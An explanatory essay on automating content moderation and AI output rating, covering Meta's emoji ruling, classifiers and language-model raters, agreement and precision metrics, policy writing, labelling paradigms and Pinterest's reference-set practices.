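# Which human judgments remain when AI content rating is automated

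## How content is rated and what automation changes

Content rating means judging a piece of content against a written standard, called a policy or guideline, and giving it a label, usually violating or not violating, safe or unsafe. For most of the history of large social media sites, people did the judging, with some help from software. Language models, which also power chatbots, now do much of it. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models have replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

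Both online platforms and AI developers rate content. Platforms rate what their users post, which is usually called content moderation. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) quotes the definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers activities, "whether automated or not", that aim to detect and address illegal content or content that breaks the provider's terms. AI developers rate what their models write, both in training, to steer a model towards some answers and away from others, and in testing, to help decide whether a model is fit to release. Unlike a model's test answer, a removed post has an author who may object.

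### One post, from rule to audit

In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a clip from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text over the video labeled them "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", and more text referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a monkey emoji. The post drew over 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it. The Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes what happened next in its ruling *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026).

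The guideline was clear enough. Meta's Hateful Conduct policy forbids comparing Black people to apes, and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji among symbols that can make the comparison. But Meta does not treat the emoji as a violation in itself, so reviewers have to weigh the imagery, caption, overlaid text and surrounding comments. In this post, the comparison was only implied.

A company should check every rater, human or machine, against a *reference set* of items that experts have labelled carefully. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes such a check, in which the company compares a new AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. The reference set is separate from the much larger pool of examples from which a model learns. At Meta, that pool comes from user reports that people have reviewed, and the Board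 asked the company to audit it for missing or outdated uses of emojis.

The *automated rater* in this case was a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. Meta's systems identified the post as potentially violating, and the classifier then labelled it non-violating. Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to limit wrongful removals. This setting lets through posts that work by implication, as this one did. Meta had also begun using language models to review content a second time, but mainly content already flagged for removal. A post that the classifier had passed was therefore unlikely to get a second review, and this post did not get one.

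*Escalation*, the step at which a person takes over from the machine, went badly. The Board says that users' reports sent the post for review, but that it was not prioritised for a human reviewer. It also says that a fault in Meta's tools assigned the post for initial assessment to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. In both accounts, the *decision* was to leave the post up.

One of the users who had reported the post then appealed, and a human reviewer upheld the decision. The user then appealed to the Board. Meta's subject-matter experts did not conclude that the post broke the rule until the Board took the case. Meta removed the post in July 2025, and the Board formally overturned the original decision in February 2026.

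The last part is the *audit*, which looks for patterns of error across many decisions. Meta told the Oversight Board that it audits all its review teams weekly. Meta also says in its reply to the ruling, *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, last updated in April 2026), that it continuously monitors the precision of its Hateful Conduct classifiers. Outsiders see little of this monitoring. In a separate decision, the Board noted that Meta had launched a new metric for enforcement precision and reviewer effectiveness but had not yet shared the data.

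The machine missed it, and so did the person who reviewed the appeal, who had the guidance available.

A chatbot's answer goes through a shorter version of the same process. For a laboratory question that a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might both ask, the guideline is the developer's usage policy. Before release, the developer runs the model on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests, and an automated grader scores the answers. OpenAI's public page of safety evaluations lists two main scores, one for not producing unsafe output and one for not refusing requests the model should have answered. A model can do well on one and worse on the other. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. Once a model is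 public, smaller classifiers can rate live traffic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that pass a flagged biology request to a less capable model, which means some users don't get the answer they wanted.

### Three generations of automation

The oldest tools match new content against known items. Software turns an image or video into a short string of data, called a hash, and compares it with a stored list. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, dates the main systems: YouTube's Content ID for copyright in 2007, PhotoDNA for child sexual abuse material in 2009, and a shared industry database of terrorist content in 2016. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so platforms prefer perceptual hashes,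 which encode features such as corners and shapes and still match after someone crops the image or adds a watermark. After the Christchurch mosque attack of 2019, users uploaded versions of the killer's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours, and the company's systems blocked about 1.2 million of them at upload. Someone must first look at the original and decide that it belongs on the list, and matching can't rate a post that resembles nothing on the list.

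Classifiers can rate content that nobody has seen before. Engineers collect a large set of examples, human raters label each one, and a learning algorithm finds statistical patterns that distinguish the labels. Platforms adopted classifiers widely from 2017. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the arrangement at its height. One model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer, and the models are trained on the reviewers' final decisions. This takes an enormous amount of human labour, and more is needed whenever a rule changes, because the model must be retrained on new labels. As Wisniak points out, most such models are trained only on people's attempts to apply the policy, not on its text, so they also pick up the raters' inconsistencies.

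Language models can take the guideline itself as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) combines an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C into one prompt q. The model then gives a probability for each label y, where P(y = 1 | q) is the probability that C violates the policy. Changing the policy can change the answer without retraining. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) notes that earlier systems encode the standard only during training, while a language model can receive it at the moment of use. How much this matters depends on how often a policy change alters the correct label. The test set that researchers built for *Case as Judge* (2026) has 50,000 posts, and a change of policy alters the correct label of 10,000 of them.

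For this generation, people mainly need to write a guideline precise enough to follow literally and provide enough trusted labels to check whether the model follows it. Putting the rules in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will interpret them faithfully. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the verdict. To address this, they trained a small model on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret whatever policy it received instead of memorising one.

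According to the same paper, large platforms mostly do not allow their frontline reviewers to use discretion. Policy teams write black-and-white rules so that thousands of reviewers will reach the same result, and leave the weighing of edge cases to a small number of specialists. Much of the work that language models are taking over was therefore rule-following by people told to keep their own views out of it, rather than judgment in a rich sense.

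Language models work alongside older classifiers. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reads a policy supplied by the user, OpenAI says it first runs smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own internal version assesses, and that a dedicated classifier may still do better on complex risks. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division, with language models reserved for sarcasm, cultural nuance and other grey areas. They also find that language models are used well beyond detection, to produce training labels, summarise evidence for reviewers, draft explanations for users and audit past decisions for bias.

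### Measuring a rater

Suppose experts have labelled a reference set of 1,000 posts, and an automated rater then labels the same posts. The numbers are invented.

| | Experts: violating | Experts: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags the post | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Rater passes the post | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
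|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that match the experts' | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of violating posts that the rater flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of acceptable posts that the rater flags | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are violating | 80 / 125 = 64% |

Accuracy flatters. A rater that passed every post without looking would score 90% here, because 90% of the posts are acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

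κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.935, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The rater flags 12.5% of posts and the experts flag 10%, so by chance both would label a post "violating" 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.0125 of the time and "acceptable" 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.7875 of the time. These add up to p_e = 0.80, so κ = (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The rater that passes everything would get 0. The formula treats both sides alike, so it can also compare two people when neither is assumed to be right.

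Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. Suppose the same rater, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, reviews 10,000 posts of which only 100 are violating. It flags 80 of those and 495 acceptable ones, so precision drops from 64% to about 14%. A company can raise precision by raising the confidence threshold, the level of certainty a classifier must reach before the system acts, but then the system misses more violations. Meta announced such a change in January 2025.

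Kayyali warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures. Critics' figures can be ambiguous too. EFF, an American digital-rights group, repeats a statistic from leaked Meta documents that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure most plausibly describes precision, meaning that 77% of the deletions were mistakes. The wording also allows it to be a false positive rate, but then Meta would have deleted three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts, which is hard to believe.

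All of these numbers except kappa are also calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If the reviewer who upheld the Brazilian post had labelled it for a test set, the classifier's miss would have counted as a correct answer.

### Why a judgment might have to come from people

There are at least three reasons to think that people must make some of the judgments in this process, however good the models become.

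One reason is that the judgment may concern a fact about people. Whether a monkey emoji demeans someone depends on how the people who send it and the people it targets understand it. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with the emoji that got the most engagement on each of Facebook and Instagram over a year. Most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some posts used the emoji to dehumanise them, some to comment on racism, and some, apparently by Black users, to joke about themselves. A model may predict these meanings well, since much of the evidence is already in writing. But whether its predictions are right depends on how people use and receive the symbol, which changes. This reason therefore requires fresh evidence from people, but not a person to label every post.

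Another reason is the need for an independent check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes fields, notes that anyone who delegates a judgment to an AI must then establish that it is correct. A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Meta says that the training data for its classifiers will now include content on which its more advanced AI has acted, which makes agreement between the two systems weaker evidence that either is right. Human labels can provide an independent check if the people did not simply adopt the machine's answer. This seems to me the weakest of the three reasons, because human checkers also fail. The same paper describes a court filing containing invented cases that neither the lawyer nor the trial judge caught.

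The remaining reason is that someone must have the authority to decide and must answer for the decision afterwards. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation involves deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's broader values, and that handing even part of this to a language model profoundly affects how the community governs itself. EFF holds that accountability becomes more urgent as automated systems become more embedded in how platforms govern speech. Even a model that matched every Oversight Board ruling would not have the Board's standing to overrule Meta.

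These reasons differ from a weaker claim they are easily confused with, that people are still better at some task. That claim may be true now but can stop being true when models improve. In 2022 Meta wrote that people could fairly easily understand small differences in wording that change a post's meaning, but that technology had a hard time getting them right. By March 2026 Meta reported having AI systems that follow regional code words and emoji meanings, and that caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers while cutting mistakes by over 60%.

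Meta says its experts will still make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", which combines two different reasons for keeping a decision with people. Complexity could stop being a reason if the next round of testing shows that models can handle complex cases. Impact could remain a reason however well the model scores. Meta's examples include the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account, where the person affected may want someone to be accountable for the result.

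## Writing the rules that raters apply

Before anyone can rate a post, someone has to write down what counts as a violation. They usually start with a principle that is too broad to apply. For example, "Nobody should face attacks for who they are" doesn't specify which groups it covers, what counts as an attack, or whether a joke or a news report is exempt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes the layers that platforms build under such a principle: platform-wide rules, then policies for particular products, then the detailed guidelines that raters use.

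Chakrabarti and colleagues used the same format for every policy they wrote to train CoPE, their small rating model: a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the policy, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples. They contrast a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence that defines violence and names the groups. A rater has to fall back on a general sense of what is offensive to apply the first, but can apply the second word by word, even if its list of groups is odd. Meta's rule in the Brazilian case has similar layers, from the ban on hateful conduct down to the list of symbols.

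The writers then revise the rules in response to hard cases. Palla and colleagues describe annotators testing a draft by inventing scenarios and edge cases, so that the writers could fix whatever caused confusion. New kinds of content require more changes after launch. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that an ideal guideline would settle how to label every possible post, and that real ones only approximate this. The Facebook guidelines that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 were 300 pages long.

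Each revision also casts doubt on the labels already given, and relabelling everything is often impractical. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually record a label but not the part of the guideline that led them to it, and proposes that they record both. A team that changed one clause could then find the labels that depended on it.

### Experts and a model label the same posts

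OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a faster way to find unclear wording. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small number of examples. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt the model to explain its labels, look for the wording that allowed both answers, and rewrite it. They repeat this until they are satisfied.

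Suppose a rule bans instructions for getting into locked cars. The experts approve a post explaining how to open your own car after losing the key, but the model flags it. The model has applied the rule as written. The experts had an exception in mind that they never wrote down, and now they can add it. In other cases the rule is clear and the model has misapplied it, so rewriting the rule would only fit it to the model's mistake. A person who knows what the rule was for has to tell these cases apart.

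OpenAI said the method cut the policy cycle from months to hours. But The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that the company also found GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained people and worse than well-trained ones in every area tested. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* doubted that the model's stated reasons would be accurate. Inaccurate reasons would matter less here than in an appeal, because the experts can check for themselves whether the policy's wording allows the model's reading.

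Chakrabarti and colleagues later built a version that needs fewer human labels, which they call Binocular Labeling. They wrote a policy, had a language model reword it as heavily as possible while keeping the meaning, and ran both versions over the same posts with an automated labelling tool. If a post got two different labels, the choice of words was affecting the result when it should not have. People reviewed only those posts and then revised the policy. The team repeated the cycle until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall:

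F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rater in the earlier worked table, with 64% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of 71%.

This saves a lot of labelling, but it assumes that matching labels are right. The same tool, built on GPT-4, applied both versions, so if it makes the same mistake with both, the labels match and no reviewer sees the error. The paper's stated aim is a policy that independent readers would apply alike, but the test measures only whether one tool applies two wordings alike.

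### How well models follow a rule they are given

CoPE's makers compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, on policies and posts held back from training.

| Harm area | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public test set) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

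When GPT-4o flagged a post for harassment, it was always right, but it found only 17% of the violations. CoPE's lead on hate speech disappears on Ethos, the external test set. The tests were only in English, and the policies left out anything that depends on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard more strictly, giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the experts' labels on all of them (*Technical Report*, 2025). The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the company's internal tool. Scores on this test can be low even when a model is usually right on each policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. Both versions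 of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 82.9% on an older moderation test with ordinary scoring.

These systems still rely on people's judgments, but at an earlier stage. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns what the risks are in practice.

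The wording of a prompt affects ratings in ways that a policy writer would not expect. Palla and colleagues had moderators label 2,115 requests for playlists on a music platform and gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several styles. A version with bullet points and sections did best, and a wordy one did worst. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but they gave different answers on some requests, and their accuracy differed from one category to another. A team that tracked only the average would miss these differences, even though a small change in punctuation or phrasing could change the decision a user gets.

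Models also have trouble with rules that permit what their training taught them to avoid. Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on four invented sets of rules in *GMP*. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the rules for shopping reviews, which ban all insults, and 0.51 under the rules for an esports chat, which allow most of them. The researchers suspect that offensive-sounding words lead models to disregard the written permission. Part of the drop may instead come from the esports rules forbidding less, since fewer posts are then violations and that alone lowers precision. The reference labels came mostly from a committee of three language models, with a human expert deciding only when all three disagreed. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 on this task by 0.03. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

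### People change the rule while they apply it

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work out what they want by grading, unlike the experts described so far, who already knew what they wanted and only needed to say it clearly.

EvalGen is a tool for developers who have to check a model's outputs in bulk. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions to a grading model. While the candidates run, the developer marks outputs good or bad. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that best matches the developer's grades, and a report card shows how closely they match.

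The score for fit uses two measures from the earlier table. Let C be the share of bad outputs that the checks catch (sensitivity) and F the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail (the false positive rate). Then

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

which is high only if the checks catch bad outputs and spare good ones. The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human input, on outputs that two of them had graded by hand. On 100 product descriptions EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE 49%, with F at 39% for both, so alignment rose from 54% to 66%. EvalGen used four checks and SPADE nine. On 84 transcripts of calls between doctors and patients the two tied, and both caught only a third of the bad outputs.

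For the user study, the researchers used a Twitter post to recruit nine practitioners who had built products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks while thinking aloud. Eight kept the default task, which was to check a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. Six started from the tool's suggestions, and one wrote a criterion before turning to them.

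Most users liked the tool as a starting point. When asked on a scale of 1 to 7 whether the finished checks matched their grades, users gave answers from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. The main reason for low confidence was that they were still unsure of their own criteria.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, but the tool made them finish the round and start a new one to do so. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another could not decide whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. One person twice gave a bad grade to an output that did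 not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues use the term *criteria drift* for this pattern, in which people have to grade outputs to find the criteria they need for grading.

The study is weak evidence about safety rules because it involved only nine developers, who worked on entity extraction for under an hour. They also set the criteria they applied, which frontline reviewers do not. The researchers doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, since the developers revised them in response to the model's output. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they see what students get wrong.

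If nobody had graded any outputs, the rule would have stayed at "all entities must be proper nouns". An automated rater could apply it without error, and a reference set labelled under the same rule would confirm the perfect score. Nothing would reveal that the people who wrote the rule would have wanted a different one. A model could replace part of the grading by collecting outputs that fit the rule badly and showing them to the rule's owner. It could also guess the owner's reaction, but the guess is useful only if the owner sometimes confirms it. People need not grade many outputs. The two participants who graded first marked between five and ten before they turned to criteria, and another thought that everyone should have to look at 20. But people need to grade again whenever the model or the content changes.

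Drift does not always improve the rules, either. The two people who relaxed "all" to "most" did so after seeing what the model tended to produce. That is sensible for entities in tweets, but relaxing a rule about dangerous chemistry this way would lower the standard to fit the model's failings. A careful team would ask someone who had not just spent an hour reading the outputs to approve such a change.

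### Enforcing one reading or recording many

The grading in that study showed what one person wanted, but when many people label the same posts, a team has to decide what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* labelling, in which the team asks raters to apply one reading of a rule and set aside their own views, from *descriptive* labelling, in which it asks raters what they believe and records the differences.

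Researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, but it can be used with many raters.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
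| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as prescriptive | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The most important result for anyone writing rules is that telling the control group to apply criteria, and giving them a brief definition, did not improve agreement. They seem to have kept using their own views. Agreement improved because of the detail in the guideline.

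High agreement does not make the guideline right, since one with a much narrower definition of hate might have produced an equally high kappa. CoPE's training relied on this. It used contradictory policies, each clear enough to give consistent labels, and CoPE's makers stated that whether any of the policies was wise did not matter for the training.

Prescriptive labelling is therefore easier to hand to a model. Once a rule is detailed enough for 20 strangers to agree on the labels, its writers have already made most of the judgments. Any remaining disagreement is a fault to fix in either the rater's work or the rule. Descriptive labelling is more like a survey of what people believe. A model may predict the results, but only people can confirm them. Such surveys are expensive. Röttger and colleagues cite one that collected labels from 641 people for just 15 posts. They also criticise most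 existing datasets because the creators chose neither purpose, so the labels neither record a range of beliefs nor apply one consistently.

A platform can ask people how they understand a word, choose a rule in light of their answers, and then have raters enforce it.

### A worked example: the reclaimed slur

Take the rule "Do not post content that demeans people for their sexual orientation." A woman posts a photo of her friends at a Pride march. Her caption reads "my favourite", followed by a slur for lesbians that she and her friends use for themselves. Raters could read the rule in at least four ways.

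| Reading | Her photo of her friends | The same caption on a stranger's photo | What the rater must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word always demeans | Violating | Violating | The text |
| The word demeans unless a member of the group uses it | Acceptable | Depends on who posted it | Who the author is |
| Only an attack demeans | Acceptable | Probably violating | Tone, target and relationship |
| The post demeans if people in the group feel demeaned | Depends on what lesbians who see it say | Probably violating | Evidence from the group, whose members may disagree |

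A model can find ambiguity in a rule. For example, one rewording might use "slurs" and another "insults", and the same post could get a different label under each. The model can also draft a precise wording for every reading, with exceptions and borderline examples. The intended readers of OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* include people who want to test policy lines and generate examples.

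It can also predict the consequences of each rule. Suppose that 1,000 old posts contain the word, 800 of them friendly and 200 hostile (the numbers are invented). If the rule treats the word as always demeaning, the platform removes all 1,000. If the rule bans the word only when it is used to attack, and the rater has the 80% sensitivity and 5% false positive rate of the earlier example, the platform removes 160 hostile posts and 40 friendly ones. Compared with the blanket ban, this leaves up 760 friendly posts and 40 hostile ones, a ratio of 19 to 1.

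Deciding whether the exchange is a good one requires weighing the harm to people who see the 40 posts against silencing the people who wrote the 760, which the calculation cannot do. Even the count of friendly posts depends on someone having decided what "friendly" means.

A platform could ask the model to choose as well, but that would not remove the choice. If the request includes an instruction to favour free expression, whoever gave the instruction has made most of the choice. Without an instruction, the model will follow whatever preference it acquired in training, and the platform will have adopted that preference without examining it.

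Automation may also tilt the choice towards the blanket ban, which needs only the text, while the other readings need facts about the author, the relationship or the audience. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* quotes the writer Maggie Nelson on this difficulty: "Words change depending on who speaks them; there is no cure". Palla and colleagues warn that policy writers may come to prefer rules that models can process over rules that suit their users. They compare this with the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which they say pushed local stations towards the same mainstream norms. The incentive is clear enough, though they have not measured its effect in content rating.

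### Can a model write the rule?

The argument that rule-writing can be automated is stronger than the slur example may suggest, because many rules can be worked out from decisions people have already made. In *CHAIRO*, Mou and Wu (2026) built a system that does this. One model, trained on labelled posts, generates cases analogous to a given post. A second model states what the cases have in common as an explicit rule. The developers then train the rating model on the rule, the analogy and the reasoning together. The rating model reached an F1 of 89.2%, 5.3 points higher than a version trained on reasoning without explicit rules.

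Three people with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules without knowing which method had produced each one, and preferred CHAIRO's to the rival method's in 85% of cases. A different model had an F1 of 88.7% when given CHAIRO's rules and 75.1% when given the rival rules. But the rival rules also came from a language model, which had seen only the post in question. Nobody compared CHAIRO's rules with rules that a policy expert had written.

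One of the paper's examples shows a limit of this approach. A post argues that discriminating against people with low exam scores does not count as discrimination. A standard model labels the post safe, but CHAIRO labels it unsafe under a rule it has written about unfair treatment of a specific group. Mou and Wu count this as a success at spotting hidden bias. But most lists of protected groups do not include people with low exam scores, and adding them is a decision about what the platform forbids. Unless earlier moderators had already made that decision, CHAIRO made new policy while appearing to apply existing policy.

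*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* objects more broadly that a language model's decisions rest on a distorted picture of past language and that AI "can only look backward", so people must drive the process. Taken literally, this claims too much. A model can apply a rule written this morning to a post written this afternoon, and a developer can put new evidence about a word into the prompt. Human policy writers also reason from precedent. But a narrower version of the objection is right. When a group reclaims a slur, the change begins with people who use the word in a way that earlier usage would have counted against them. A model can notice the change only after these people have produced enough examples, though perhaps sooner than a policy team would, and it cannot be one of the people whose use of the word makes the change.

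### Who has the authority to set the rule

On a large platform, the company's policy staff decide the rules. In self-governing communities, volunteer moderators write the guidelines and argue about them, mostly in public. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* predicts that automation will weaken this arrangement even where members still write the rules. Members who no longer apply a rule lose the knowledge they gained from applying it, and moderators may keep the prompt secret so that nobody can word posts to get around it.

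Putting rules in prompts also gives authority to people who were never formally granted it. Palla and colleagues observe that an engineer who adjusts a prompt for accuracy can change what the platform enforces while the published policy stays the same. They suggest a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change and the reason for it. This would help an auditor find out who changed what. The company would still have to decide which changes need a policy team's approval, because requiring it for every minor edit would be unworkable.

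Models give their maker's instructions priority over those of the businesses that build on them, including the platform, so a community's rule is one instruction among several and not the highest. The Model Spec governs OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour and says that OpenAI wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape".

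There is only modest evidence that users shape the rules. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback on an earlier version, and lists it among the ways that OpenAI checks whether its models follow the document. Such feedback is descriptive labelling in Röttger's sense. OpenAI can learn from it what users think of an answer or a rule, but the users get no vote, and 1,000 volunteers may not resemble the hundreds of millions of people the rules affect.

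The Model Spec has also become less like a rulebook. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version that was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request and gave default guidance on formatting and tone. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision removed much of the detailed style guidance but kept firm boundaries set by OpenAI.

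This moves some interpretation from the text to the model and makes the outputs harder to rate. Graders can check whether an answer used bullet points when a rule forbids them. Judging whether it showed care is closer to the task of Röttger's control group, who had a short definition and little else. To get consistent grades, OpenAI will have to write the detailed guideline that the public document leaves out, and the public can comment on that guideline only if OpenAI publishes it.

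## Expert reference labels and how many are needed

However detailed a guideline is, someone has to decide how it applies to particular posts, and for the reference set, experts do this. Their time is expensive, so a company wants to know how few expert labels it needs and how much cheap automated labels can supplement them.

### How Pinterest builds its reference set

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has published an unusually full account of its own system. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) ranks the sources of labels in a "Pyramid of Truth". The policy experts who wrote the guideline are at the top and have the last word on its meaning. Subject-matter experts come next, highly trained specialists whose labels go into the reference set, which Pinterest calls the golden set. Leads are third, experienced reviewers who oversee the large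 workforce at the base. The base also includes language models and older classifiers. Labels become cheaper and less trustworthy toward the base.

The ranking reflects authority as well as skill. Tian and colleagues count a label as trustworthy if it reflects the intent of the written policy, and the highest-ranked people are those whose intent the policy expresses.

Because the golden set has to stay small, the choice of items matters. Pinterest aims for variety, since a random sample of what users see would be almost entirely harmless pictures and would rarely test a rater. Its software turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together, and sorts the embeddings into 256 clusters. Coverage is the share of clusters with at least one item in the golden set, so a set with items in 192 clusters has 75% coverage.

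To pick the next batch, the team gathers candidates from user reports and from the samples it takes to measure prevalence. A classifier then predicts, from each item's embedding, how likely the item is to be in the golden set already. Items with low scores look unlike those the experts have labelled, so they go to the experts first. This makes good use of expert hours, but the score depends on how images look, so a familiar picture with a new and hateful caption could get a high score and never reach an expert.

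Pinterest also ties each label to one version of the policy and freezes each release of the golden set after publication. When a policy changes, the experts relabel the existing set under the new rule and keep both sets of labels. Comparing the two shows the policy team which items get a different label before enforcement changes. The company then rescores all its raters using only the new labels.

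Frozen versions of the reference set also help explain a drop in a rater's score. If the same model with the same prompt does worse on an old version, neither the content nor the rule can be the cause, so engineers look for a bug or an unnoticed software change. If it does worse only on newly added items, the content has probably changed.

### Raters who agree and are all wrong

Pinterest uses Cohen's kappa to check whether its raters agree with each other, and separately uses the golden set to check whether they are right. Low agreement suggests an unclear policy or poor training. High agreement with low correctness suggests that the raters have all misunderstood the policy in the same way. For example, if a nudity rule exempts breastfeeding but the training course leaves out the exemption, twenty reviewers could agree perfectly and remove every breastfeeding photo. Adding twenty more from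 the same course would only strengthen the apparent consensus.

Language models share misunderstandings as well. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models language-inference questions that many people had already answered. Each question asks whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers marked answers right or wrong against a single standard answer, the panel of 32 was equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes, because the models tended to fail on the same items. People also disagree on many of these items, so the researchers also compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread among people. By that measure, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human answers, depending on the task. They estimated that adding an unlimited number of similar models would raise this figure to at most 4.

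The choice of models matters more than their number. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced up to two of the most accurate members with weaker ones that made different mistakes. This raised their measure of variety by 25 to 56% and the panel's accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points. But they had to compare all the models with human answers to find out which ones made different mistakes.

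### How the models compared with people

Tian and colleagues scored several raters on a golden set for adult content. They published the scores only as percentage-point differences from the score of a single non-expert reviewer. The team tuned "balanced" prompts for overall quality and "cautious" prompts for few false positives.

| Rater | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
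| Majority vote of three non-experts | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, cautious | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

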